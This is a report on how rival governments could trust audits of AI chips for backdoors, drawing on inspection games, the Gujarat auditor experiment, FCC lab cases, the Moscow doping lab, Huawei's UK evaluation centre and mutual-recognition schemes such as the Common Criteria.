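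The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of comparisons. *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates*, which concerns the marks that tools leave on cut wire, gives the chance of at least one false match in *n* comparisons as 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ, where *e* is the error rate of a single comparison. If a lab examines 299 chips, as in the earlier sampling example, and has a 1% false alarm rate for each chip, it has a 95% chance of raising at least one false alarm over a clean batch. To keep the rate for the whole audit at 1%, as in the running example, the lab would need a rate of about one false alarm per 30,000 chips.

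### Testing the lab

A relying party can measure a lab's skill by planting altered chips among the ones it examines. If the lab's miss rate is *m*, it will catch all of 30 planted chips with probability (1 − *m*)³⁰. That probability is 0.05 when *m* is 9.5%, so a lab that catches all 30 can be said with 95% confidence to have a miss rate below about 10%. Supporting the 5% miss rate assumed in the example would require 59 planted chips, all caught. The extra testing would hardly change the conclusion, since a clean report would leave a suspicion of 10.7% at a miss rate of 9.5%, compared with 9.4% at a miss rate of 5%.

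The bound holds only for alterations like the planted ones. Planted chips also can't expose a lab that lies only about the one batch that matters to whoever controls it. Such a lab reports the planted chips correctly and then clears that batch. If it is as skilled as an honest lab, it will score just as well, so *c* should stay at 20% after the test.

A perfect score can even be evidence against the lab. An honest lab that detects 95% of altered chips has only a 21% chance of catching 30 out of 30. If the relying party knew this, and believed that any captured lab would have had a list of the planted chips in advance, a perfect score should raise its estimate of *c* from 20% to 54%.

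Planted chips can expose a dishonest lab if the lab cannot tell them from the real samples. The lab must then either report alterations it was supposed to hide or fail the test. The relying party therefore has to disguise where every chip came from, and international inspectorates have developed ways to do this for other kinds of sample.

### Inspections that change behaviour

So far, the 30% suspicion has been a fixed starting point. But a state deciding whether to cheat will consider how likely the lab is to report it. Inspection games are mathematical models of this contest between an inspector with limited resources and a party that may break the rules. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned some of the first serious studies of these games in the early 1960s, according to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004).

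An early example is a RAND memorandum by Dresher (1962), *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. In it, an inspector may examine a fixed number of items, such as products from an assembly line, and must allow for an opponent who tampers with the collection being sampled. Von Stengel (2014) later extended the mathematics in *Recursive Inspection Games* to cover repeated violations with different rewards.

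The simplest version has two periods, one inspection and one planned violation. The violator can see whether the inspector has come. If the inspector always came in the first period, the violator would wait for the second. Suppose the violator gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 1 from a detected one. The inspector's best plan is to come in the first period with probability one third, and otherwise to save the visit for the second. A violation in the first period then succeeds two times out of three, for an average gain of 1/3. Waiting also yields an average of 1/3, because the violator then acts only if the inspector has already used the visit. The plan favours saving the visit because an unused inspection still deters a violation in the second period.

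Von Stengel shows that if the inspector can commit to that random schedule in advance, the other party will obey the rules as long as any inspections remain. Avenhaus and Canty's *Inspector Leadership* (1996) examines how credibly announcing an inspection policy can deter violations. Such announcements are especially useful when audits can produce false alarms that hurt both sides. In Avenhaus's model, an inspector who was certain of compliance would prefer to skip the audit and avoid a false alarm, but then the other party would have a reason to cheat. Announcing a binding policy beforehand removes the inspector's temptation to skip the audit.

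The model also gives a condition for deterrence. Let *G* be the gain from an undetected violation and *S* the penalty for a detected one. If the violation goes unreported with probability *u*, cheating yields *uG* − (1 − *u*)*S* on average, which is a loss when:

u < S / (S + G)

In the running example, *u* is 0.24, the same as the denominator of the first formula. Cheating would therefore be worthwhile only if the gain exceeded about three times the penalty. A lab that could not be captured would deter violations worth up to 19 times the penalty.

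But an inspected party usually knows whether it has captured the lab, even though the relying party does not. If it has, *u* is 1 and the audit does not deter it. Suppose 30% of inspected states want to cheat and, independently, 20% control the lab. If only states that control the lab dare to cheat, the chance of a violation is 6%. All of those violations will get a clean report, so reading the report leaves the suspicion at 6%. The audit was still useful, because it prevented most of the cheating before the lab examined anything.

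Deterrence can also make adverse findings more ambiguous. O'Neill argues that this can happen when a verification system improves, because the other side is less likely to have risked a violation. Suppose that nobody can capture the mediocre lab from earlier, which has a 70% detection rate and 5% false alarms. If the chance of cheating under that lab is 30%, an adverse report raises suspicion to 86%. If an equally honest lab with a 95% detection rate and 1% false alarms reduces the chance of cheating to 1%, an adverse report from it raises suspicion only to 49%. O'Neill was responding to Reagan administration officials who wanted verification to give unambiguous evidence of Soviet violations. By that standard the better lab would look like a failure, even though it had prevented nearly all the cheating.

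Inspection games mostly assume that the inspector wants to catch violators. *Optimal contracts for agents who play inspection games*, a project description on the German research portal Forschung Sachsen-Anhalt, points out that the standard model does not specify whom the inspector works for or where its reward for catching someone comes from. The project adds a principal, who is harmed by violations, receives the fines and pays the inspector.

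## What keeps an auditor honest?

An auditor has less reason to tell the truth if the party it inspects can hire and fire it, yet this is the normal arrangement. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that they knew of no market in which the audited party did not hire its auditor directly. A lab that examined Nvidia's chips at Nvidia's expense would be in the same position, so a rival government would think it more likely to be captured.

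### The parts of independence

Independence has several parts, and a lab can have one without the others. The party that chooses the lab can shop for a lenient one, and the party that pays it can make the fee depend on the result. Even if a common fund paid every lab a flat fee, labs with a reputation for leniency would get more work as long as the inspected party still picked the lab.

An owner can have influence even if it neither picks the lab nor pays for the test. In November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates devices that emit radio waves, stopped recognising a testing lab in Shenzhen because a Chinese state-owned company held 15% of it. According to *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake* (D'Attaray, 2026), the lab had argued that the state-owned company did not control it, since a subsidiary of the Swiss testing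 group SGS owned the other 85%, appointed seven of the ten directors and selected the general manager. The argument failed because the stake exceeded the FCC's 10% limit. An ownership limit is easy to apply because company records show who holds what, whereas pressure on a lab's staff may leave no record.

The laws where a lab operates may matter more than who owns it. The FCC asked the Shenzhen lab about its duties under Chinese laws on intelligence, cybersecurity and cryptography, according to Eleos Compliance's *FCC Proceeding to Withdraw Recognition of Accredited Test Laboratory*. A wholly Swiss-owned lab in Shenzhen would have to obey the same laws. Beijing could ask an American lab a similar question, since US law lets the government secretly demand data from companies. A power to demand data is not a power to order a false report, but a government that already suspects the host country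 may not be reassured by that difference.

A lab's honesty also depends on whether anyone repeats its work. If nobody does, even a lab with no ties to the inspected party can save money by inventing results. Repeating the work could expose invented results, so honesty may be safer even for a lab that depends on the inspected party.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for heavily polluting factories. Each factory hired an auditor, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while the work cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all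 the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues, working with the regulator, randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits. The researchers chose these factories' auditors at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then visited unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fund rewarded accuracy, measured against these repeat readings. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

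Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. This made it possible to compare directly how honest the auditors were under each system.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just under the legal limit, in auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the legal limit, in repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |
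| Excess of legal readings in auditors' reports over repeat measurements, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Average understatement of pollution | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of factories as over the limit for dust, while the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors apparently chose numbers that would pass without attracting attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about four fifths. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the reform did not work merely by attracting more honest firms.

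Factories in the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at factories under the old system. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of that gap, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the worst polluters, while the share of readings within the law hardly changed. This is probably because more honest reports changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was prepared to act on them. It rarely imposed its harshest penalties for small violations, but it threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

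The experiment cannot show which part of the reform improved the audits, because random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements were introduced together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers, and without random assignment, factories would still rehire lenient auditors. The effect of the reward for accuracy can be partly separated from the rest, because the reward started a year later. Reported pollution in the new system then rose by 0.26 standard deviations, although something else may have changed at the same time. A government that adopted only central payment could not cite the experiment as evidence that it would work.

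Later research supports some of the parts separately. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid, and when the same individual had visited the factory before. Nobody assigned these arrangements at random, so the factories that paid for their own audits may simply have been better run. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) examined Chinese cities, where local officials had reason to understate air pollution. When automatic monitors replaced the old ones, reported particle levels immediately rose by 35%. This case is closer to a dispute between states because the suspected party was part of a government, but the central government wanted accurate figures and could impose the change.

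Gujarat's regulator likewise had authority over both the factories and the auditors. Two rival governments have no such regulator above them. They could pay into a joint fund and choose a lab at random from a list both had approved, but few labs can strip an advanced chip layer by layer, and each government might reject labs on the other's territory. Measurements are also harder to repeat. The colleges that rechecked the auditors' readings could return to the same chimney, but stripping a chip destroys it, so a second lab would have to test a different one.

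### Copied results from an accredited lab

SLG-CPC Test Laboratory, a commercial lab in Dongguan, China, tested electronic devices for sale in the United States. The American Association for Laboratory Accreditation had accredited it, and the FCC had recognised it since 2021. The FCC requires labs to be accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for competence and impartiality.

In March 2026 FCC staff asked the lab why its reports on different products contained the same test data. The lab did not dispute the finding and listed 21 more product codes with the same problem, according to the FCC's *Order Instituting Proceeding to Withdraw Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026). On 9 June the FCC began proceedings to withdraw the lab's recognition. It provisionally counted 33 false or incorrect reports from the lab, which had supported roughly 300 applications.

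The order does not allege that the Chinese state was involved. Ordinary commercial motives would be enough to explain the conduct, since copying a report is cheaper than testing a device. It is less clear whether the lab was dishonest or badly run. The FCC's *In Latest ‘Bad Labs’ Move, Chairman Carr Announces Enforcement Action* (2026) says the lab conceded submitting falsified reports, but according to the order, the lab admitted to "improperly reused test data" and blamed poor review by its staff. The FCC provisionally called the conduct wilful, a legal term that covers careless disregard as well as intent.

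Accreditation had not prevented any of this. The FCC found the copying by comparing reports, which would not have worked if the lab had invented new numbers for each product. The regulator would then have had to retest the devices. Even though the copying was visible in the reports, most of the cases on the final list came from the lab's own admission.

The lab had 35 days to respond, until 14 July. A week after that deadline, the FCC's *Chairman Carr Announces National Security Enforcement Actions* (2026) still described the case only as a proceeding that had begun. The same release announced a proceeding against another lab, Shenzhen STS Test Services, over duplicated results for 40 products. The headline of *FCC Withdraws Recognition of Testing Lab Filing False Test Results* (In Compliance Magazine) reports SLG-CPC's removal, but the article's text calls the withdrawal "pending". The FCC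 does not appear to have announced a final decision on SLG-CPC.

### The Moscow laboratory

The Moscow anti-doping laboratory was skilled, but it lied for its government. It was accredited by the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which sets the rules for drug testing in international sport. WADA requires accredited labs to meet ISO/IEC 17025 and pass regular proficiency tests.

Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor whom WADA appointed to investigate, described the scheme in two reports in 2016. From about 2011 to 2015, lab staff screened athletes' urine and passed positive results to Russia's deputy sports minister, who decided which athletes to protect. For those athletes, the lab entered a negative result in WADA's database.

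This was too risky at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi because foreign experts were present, so the conspirators swapped the samples instead. Staff passed bottles at night through a hole in the wall of the secure area. Officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, had found a way to open the supposedly tamper-proof caps, and the conspirators replaced the contents with clean urine that the athletes had provided months earlier. Even an honest analyst would then have reported a negative result.

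Accreditation did not detect the Moscow lab's fraud because it tested only whether the lab could find banned substances. The lab had to be able to find them to know which results to hide. Proficiency tests had the same weakness as planted chips. When a sample came from WADA, the ministry had no athlete to protect, so the lab could report the result truthfully. WADA nearly suspended the lab in 2013 over the quality of its work, but let it keep its accreditation through the Sochi Games.

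Insiders exposed the scheme. Vitaly Stepanov, who had worked for Russia's anti-doping agency, began sending WADA information in 2010, when WADA had little power to investigate. In December 2014 the German broadcaster ARD aired a documentary based largely on evidence from Stepanov and his wife, the runner Yuliya Stepanova. WADA told the lab to keep its stored samples, but its director, Grigory Rodchenkov, had 1,417 of them destroyed shortly before WADA's inspectors arrived. WADA suspended the lab in November 2015. Rodchenkov moved to the United States and described the Sochi swaps to the *New York Times* the following May.

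Rodchenkov had run the fraud, so his testimony alone was weak evidence. McLaren's team looked for physical evidence that did not depend on it. They found scratches inside the caps of stored Sochi bottles, which suggested someone had forced the bottles open. Some samples contained more salt than a human body could produce, apparently because someone had added salt to make the clean urine resemble the original. Two samples from female ice hockey players contained male DNA.

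WADA then uncovered another deception because it had a copy of the lab's database outside Russia, which a whistleblower had provided in 2017. When Russia handed over the official version in January 2019, WADA compared the two and found that someone had deleted and altered results.

Exposing the lab did not show which athletes had cheated. In February 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned penalties against 28 Russians because there was too little evidence against each of them. A government that discovered years of false chip audits would likewise know that the lab's clean reports were worthless, but not which chips had been altered.

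### Huawei's centre in Britain

Britain tried to get honest findings from a lab owned by the company under inspection. Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, opened its Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement with the British government. The centre examined Huawei's products for weaknesses that could endanger British networks. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* explains that the centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary. Huawei paid for it. The staff who examined the equipment held British security clearances.

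In June 2013 a parliamentary committee questioned whether Huawei's Cyber Security Evaluation Centre could act independently of the company's headquarters. It recommended that the staff work for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). At a minimum, it wanted stronger oversight and more government involvement in choosing the staff. The government took this weaker option, so the staff stayed on Huawei's payroll. From 2014 an Oversight Board reported on the centre each year. A senior GCHQ official chaired it, and its members came from the government, telecoms operators and Huawei.

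Oversight reports on Huawei became more critical despite the company's funding. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) concluded that the centre had met its obligations to provide assurance about risks to national security. The board's next report warned that faults in Huawei's engineering had created "new risks in the UK telecommunications networks", as quoted in Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware*. By 2020 the board was discussing a flaw of "national significance" and had seen nothing to give it confidence in Huawei's repair programme, according to Converge Digest. Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices* reported that the board still judged the risks manageable.

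These findings are credible partly because they hurt the company that paid for the work. Although Beijing could object that a British intelligence official chaired the board, Huawei largely accepted the engineering criticisms and in 2018 promised to spend $2 billion on improving its software.

The centre was therefore able to find and report flaws, though it was less able to explain them. British officials did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects, but a deliberate backdoor can look like a programming mistake, and it is hard to pick out in badly written software that already contains many mistakes.

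The centre also had trouble proving that the code it examined matched the software in the equipment. Its staff read source code, the text that programmers write, which a program called a compiler turns into the binary code that network equipment runs. To show that the two match, a lab compiles the source code itself and compares the result with the software in the equipment. The comparison is difficult when identical source code produces different binaries, which can happen if the compiler adds details such as the date or if the result depends on how the maker has set up its computers.

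Huawei's process for building its software was too disorderly for this test to work on a large scale. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, more than eight years after the centre opened, nobody could be confident that Huawei had built the software in British networks from exactly the code the centre had reviewed. The centre's criticisms were still useful, since a flaw in the reviewed code was at least evidence of bad engineering, but a clean review would have shown little about the equipment in use.

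The arrangement also depended on the equipment staying much the same. In 2020 new US sanctions restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. British officials expected the company to redesign its products around other components and judged that they could no longer provide enough assurance. The government then ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

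### Who audits the auditors?

Whoever checks the auditors must also be kept honest. The engineering colleges kept Gujarat's auditors honest for two years, but Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might have begun colluding with the auditors over a longer period. The FCC has tried to police more than one level of checker. Its *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2025) requires accreditation bodies, as well as labs, to disclose every ownership stake of 5% or more.

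Adding another level of oversight, like adding a second lab, helps little if the same party can capture both the old and the new. The chain of oversight has to end with someone the relying party already trusts, which for a suspicious government usually means its own experts. Rival governments do not trust the same experts, so a single chain will not satisfy both. Each government needs a point where its own people can check the evidence.

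Random repeat checks are a good defence against a lab that cuts corners every week, but a weak one against a lab that has to lie only once, about a shipment of chips worth billions. Suppose that exposure would cost a lab $50 million in future profits, and that checkers repeat 20% of its examinations and catch every false finding they recheck. Ten false findings would carry an 89% chance of exposure. A single false finding would carry a 20% chance, for an expected cost of $10 million, so a larger bribe would be worth taking.

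Rotation is a popular remedy, but it did not prevent widespread false reporting under the old system in Gujarat, where an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row. This was presumably because the factory chose the replacement. Rotation may still help when somebody else chooses, as the finding about repeat visits in the supply-chain audits suggests. But a new auditor has to learn the client's affairs, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where this is expensive. A lab might need years to understand the design of an AI chip, so it could make more sense to rotate the people who sign the findings than the whole lab.

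Whistleblowers can expose lies that outside checks miss. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds they studied in US healthcare, where informants can claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards. The FCC adopted confidential channels in April for people in the testing industry to report violations (FCC, 2026). Rewards and confidential channels help less if the lab's own government ordered the lie. Stepanov and Rodchenkov both left Russia, and an agreement between rivals would have to offer informants a safe place to go. It would also need a way to test their claims, because a government could send a false informant to discredit an honest lab.

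Records outside the lab's control make tampering easier to detect. WADA could show that someone had altered the Moscow database because it had an earlier copy. A chip lab could lodge its raw images with both governments before anyone knew the finding, using sealed copies if the images contained trade secrets. Neither government could then replace them without being detected. Publishing only the finding offers much less protection, and a government can stop publishing at any time. The Huawei board's annual reports have not appeared since 2021. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* attributes the decision not to publish to Nadine Dorries, then the culture secretary, and Total Telecom reported that it was unclear whether anyone was still producing the reports.

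Liability gives a commercial lab something to lose. The FCC can end a lab's American business by withdrawing recognition, and customers may be able to sue. A state laboratory acting on orders has little reason to fear a fine that its government will pay, so the penalty has to fall on the state. In December 2019 WADA barred Russia from competing under its own name and flag at major events for four years because of tampering with the Moscow database. The Court of Arbitration for Sport halved the penalty a year later. WADA's penalty came almost six years after the Sochi Games, which is long enough for an AI chip to become obsolete.

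## How does one country come to accept another's test results?

Regulators routinely accept results from foreign labs they have never visited. They can do this because a national body assesses each country's labs, and the national bodies assess one another. Governments and industries built this system to make trade cheaper by sparing manufacturers from repeating the same test in every market. A government that suspects a chip contains a backdoor has a harder problem, but it would probably start with the same system, because no other connects so many countries' labs.

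### Accreditation and peer evaluation

The bottom layer is ISO/IEC 17025, the standard that both the FCC and WADA require their labs to meet. A lab that follows it must use methods it has shown to work, calibrate its instruments, estimate the uncertainty of its results, keep records detailed enough for someone to repeat the test, and deal with pressures that could bias its staff.

The standard applies both to a lab that measures lead in paint and to one that photographs circuits. Accreditation therefore comes with a scope, a list of the tests the lab has proved it can do. If a chip lab's scope covered only measuring power consumption, its accreditation would be no evidence that it could find a hardware Trojan. To add Trojan detection, the lab would have to show an assessor how often its method succeeds. The German trial with 40 hidden changes produced that kind of evidence, but only for chips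 of 28 nanometres and above.

Assessors from a national accreditation body visit a lab, watch its staff work, inspect its records and come back at intervals. China has one such body, CNAS, while the United States has several, including the one that accredited the Dongguan lab with the copied results. Each accreditation body undergoes peer evaluation, in which a team from other countries' bodies examines its files and watches its assessors at work in a lab. A body that passes can sign an agreement under which the signatories treat one another's accreditations as equivalent to their own.

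Until the end of 2025, two organisations ran these agreements worldwide. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) covered labs, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) mainly covered bodies that certify products and companies' management systems. They decided to merge in 2019 and founded the new organisation in October 2024, according to the Spanish accreditation body ENAC. The new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026), admitted 156 accreditation bodies in 2025 and began full operations on 1 January 2026 with its own recognition arrangement. Regional groups sit between it and the national bodies. According to *International Recognition*, by IAAC, the group for the Americas, a regional group needs the global organisation's recognition before its members' accreditations count internationally.

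*Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, from the British accreditation body UKAS, sums up the aim as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". The agreements cannot guarantee this, because accreditation bodies, not regulators, sign them. A regulator can still insist on labs it chooses itself, and the FCC has begun to exclude Chinese labs regardless of their accreditation.

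Peer evaluation would not have exposed the Moscow anti-doping laboratory either, because it too checks competence more than honesty.

### Three agreements compared

Accreditation alone does not oblige anyone to accept a test result. That takes a further agreement, and existing agreements differ in how much their members accept from one another. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has one for chemical safety studies. The IECEE, part of the International Electrotechnical Commission, runs one for electrical products. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) covers security evaluations of computer products.

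| | OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data | IECEE scheme | CCRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members accept | Data from safety studies | Test reports and certificates | Security certificates, mostly at low levels of scrutiny |
| Who checks whom | National inspectors check labs, and OECD teams check the inspectors | Experts from member bodies assess one another's certifiers and labs | National agencies oversee labs, and agencies from other members review them |
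| Who belongs | OECD countries and partners such as India and Brazil | Certification bodies from more than 50 countries, including China and the United States | 36 countries, including the United States and India but not China or Russia |
| When a party may refuse | The lab did not follow the agreed methods, or its national authority does not inspect it | National requirements differ, or the product is not the one the lab tested | Acceptance would conflict with national law, or the product would protect classified information |

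The OECD's rules began as a response to fraud. In the 1970s American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large commercial lab, had invented safety data for chemicals and drugs. The US government then issued rules known as Good Laboratory Practice, which the OECD adapted for its members. A lab must write a plan before each study, put one person in charge of the study and archive the raw data, so that an inspector can later reconstruct what happened.

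Since 1981, OECD governments have had to accept safety data from another member country if the lab followed both these rules and the OECD's guidelines for the particular test, according to the OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021). *Being signed up to the OECD mutual acceptance of data agreement* (2019), from the British regulator MHRA, stresses that this obligation is legally binding. But governments need not accept data from a lab that its national authority does not regularly inspect, according to the British guidance *Selection and use of GLP test sites located outside the UK*.

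Countries outside the OECD can join, but a newcomer must first agree to accept the members' data. The members need not accept the newcomer's data until an OECD team has evaluated its inspectors, according to the OECD's guidance for non-members. India and Brazil were among seven partners with full status in 2021, but China was not. A small economy may tolerate these unequal terms to gain access to large markets. Two rival powers would be unlikely to agree on which should accept the other's data first.

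Under the OECD system, governments accept each other's test data without having to accept the conclusions drawn from it, and this is the system's most useful feature for a hardware audit. A regulator may have to accept a foreign study of a pesticide's effects on rats, but it can still ban a pesticide that the other country allows. For chips, a lab would hand over its images and measurements, and each government would decide for itself whether they show a backdoor. The government would no longer depend on the lab's judgement, but it would still have to believe that the images were genuine and came from the right chip.

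Members of the IECEE scheme go a step further and accept finished test reports. A manufacturer has a product tested once against an international standard, for instance on electric shock and fire, then takes the report and certificate to certification bodies in other countries. These bodies can issue their own approvals without repeating the tests, adding new ones only where national requirements differ. They may also ask for a sample to confirm that it is the same product. The China Quality Certification Centre and the American company UL Solutions both take part. One of the standards covers computing equipment, so a manufacturer could use the scheme for a server full of AI chips.

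American and Chinese bodies can therefore rely on each other's tests even while their governments are in dispute over the same hardware. But it is easier to cooperate on electrical safety than on backdoors. An importing country can cheaply repeat a safety test on any unit it buys, and if a product passed when it should have failed, it may catch fire and expose the mistake. Neither government would gain much from a faulty power supply in the other's data centre. A backdoor is expensive to look for, may never be noticed, and could benefit the government that hosts the lab.

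### Common Criteria

The CCRA is the closest of the three to a hardware audit. The Common Criteria are an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408, for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and the chips in bank cards. Patel (2026), a former evaluator at an American lab, describes the process in *SoK: Failure Modes in Common Criteria Product Evaluation*. The product's maker writes a document called the Security Target, which lists the product's security claims and specifies which parts the lab will examine. Evaluators set up the product according to the maker's instructions, test each claim, look for weaknesses and write a technical report. A national agency reviews that report, issues the certificate, and publishes the Security Target and a certification report. The lab's technical report is not published, so a foreign government has to accept the conclusion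 without seeing most of the evidence.

The maker also chooses and pays the lab, the same arrangement that produced so many false readings in Gujarat. The national agency reviews the lab's work, a safeguard that was missing in Gujarat. Patel nevertheless points out that commercial pressure can influence the search for weaknesses, because how deep the search goes depends on the evaluator's skill and remaining time.

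Eighteen members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) issue certificates and another 18 only accept them, according to its membership list. A country that wants to issue certificates must let experts from other members observe its certification agency at work, and it is reviewed again every few years. Rival countries can both be members. India issues certificates, and Pakistan, represented by its Ministry of Defence, is among the countries that only accept them. Their membership does not show that Pakistani officials rely on Indian certificates when they buy equipment.

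CCRA members can also leave certification to others. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019, though it still recognises them. Its National Cyber Security Centre explained in the CCRA's *News and Events* (2025) that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to security as a whole, and that few British companies wanted the service.

The strength of an evaluation depends partly on its Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), which runs from 1 to 7. At EAL2, the maker must describe the product's interfaces and basic design to the lab, but it does not have to show any source code or circuit design until EAL4.

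Until 2014, CCRA members recognised one another's certificates up to EAL4. The new agreement, which they ratified that September, generally limits recognition to EAL2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI. Recognition can extend to methods from EAL4 if a product is evaluated against a collaborative Protection Profile, a set of requirements that an international group has written for one type of product, according to the CCRA's *Certified Products*. Without such a profile, other members recognise a certificate at EAL3 or above only as EAL2.

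The limit exists because deeper evaluations depend more on the individual lab's judgement, so it is harder for members to be confident that another country's lab would have reached the same result. Even countries that are mostly allies were unwilling to rely on one another for the deeper work. If China joined and an American lab certified an Nvidia chip, the evaluation that Beijing had to recognise would not normally require anyone to look at the circuits.

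Members can also refuse to recognise a certificate if doing so would conflict with their laws, or if they plan to use the product to protect classified information. The arrangement is not legally binding. A government that wanted to reject a rival's finding about AI chips could easily justify doing so.

Recognising another country's certificate does not oblige a government to let the product into its own country. In 2020 Spain's certification agency certified software for one of Huawei's 5G base stations. Britain recognises Spanish certificates but still excluded Huawei from its 5G networks that year, for reasons that the certificate, which covered one product's security functions, did not address.

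China has adopted the Common Criteria as a national standard, GB/T 18336, and has its own evaluation centre, but its certificates are not recognised under the CCRA. China and the CCRA's members would each have reasons to distrust the other's certifiers. Western researchers have linked the Chinese centre to the Ministry of State Security. The American certification agency is based at Fort Meade, where the National Security Agency has its headquarters, and the Spanish agency is part of the national intelligence service. Allies may value the expertise of such agencies, but China would presumably see them as among the most likely sources of a backdoor.

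### Deeper recognition in Europe

Some European countries went further than the CCRA. Their agreement, SOG-IS (2010), allowed members to recognise each other's certificates up to EAL4, and up to EAL7 for two kinds of hardware, one being smart cards and similar devices. Only agencies that had passed a stricter review by the other members could issue certificates at those higher levels.

This shows that governments can accept foreign findings about the inside of a chip, but the conditions were favourable. The members were few and friendly, most were bound by EU law, and the leading smart card makers were European. The labs also shared detailed methods for attacking the same narrow class of chips, which are far smaller and simpler than an AI processor.

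The European Union has since replaced these national arrangements with a common scheme, the EUCC, which has applied since February 2025. A certificate issued in one member state is valid in all of them. Agencies that issue certificates at the "high" level of assurance must undergo peer assessment. The public database *Common Criteria*, from sec-certs, lists a French EUCC certificate of June 2026 for software used in electronic passports. A country outside the EU needs a recognition agreement with the Union to issue EUCC certificates, so the deeper level of trust does not automatically extend beyond the EU.

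### Two flaws in certified chips

European evaluation of smart card chips is probably the best test of how much certified hardware audits can find. The labs have access to the source code and specialise in attacks on chips, and the makers want their chips to pass. Yet for years the labs missed two flaws in chips from the German company Infineon.

| | ROCA | EUCLEAK |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | October 2017 | September 2024 |
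| What the attacker needed | The victim's public key | Physical access to the device for a few minutes |
| Time unnoticed | At least five years | 14 years |
| Evaluations or certificates involved | 16 certificates linked directly to the flaw, and 119 that refer to those | About 80 evaluations |

ROCA was a mistake in how Infineon's software generated keys for RSA, a common method of encryption and digital signature. An RSA key pair is built from two large secret prime numbers, and anyone who can work them out from the public key can impersonate its owner. Infineon's software chose primes with a recognisable structure, which made them much easier to work out. The flaw had been in certified devices since at least 2012, according to *ROCA*, a web page by CRoCS, the Czech research group that discovered the flaw.

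The structure also left a statistical trace in the public keys. A lab could in principle have noticed it by generating many keys and studying them, without opening a chip, but the evaluators apparently did not think to check.

Recognition then made the damage harder to trace. Estonia's national identity cards used an affected chip and held a French certificate. In June 2017 an Austrian organisation warned all EU members, but the warning named two other products and a company that had built on the chip, rather than Infineon. The Estonian government did not learn that its cards were affected until early September, shortly before local elections in which citizens could vote online with the cards.

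Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, tried to reconstruct what Estonia could have learned from public documents. They started from the two products in the warning and followed references between certificates to more than a hundred others. Estonia's was not among them because its card used a different certified chip with the same faulty software. They could find Estonia's certificate only by starting from the software. Members of a recognition agreement therefore need a way to tell one another quickly when a finding turns out to be wrong, and a record of which other findings depend on it.

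*Chain of trust* (2024), a study of how certificates refer to one another, found that over 10% of all certified products rely on the security functions of about a dozen chips. When a second lab evaluates a passport built on one of these chips, it usually accepts the chip's certificate and tests only what the passport maker has added. Certificates from two countries may therefore rest on the same examination of the hardware.

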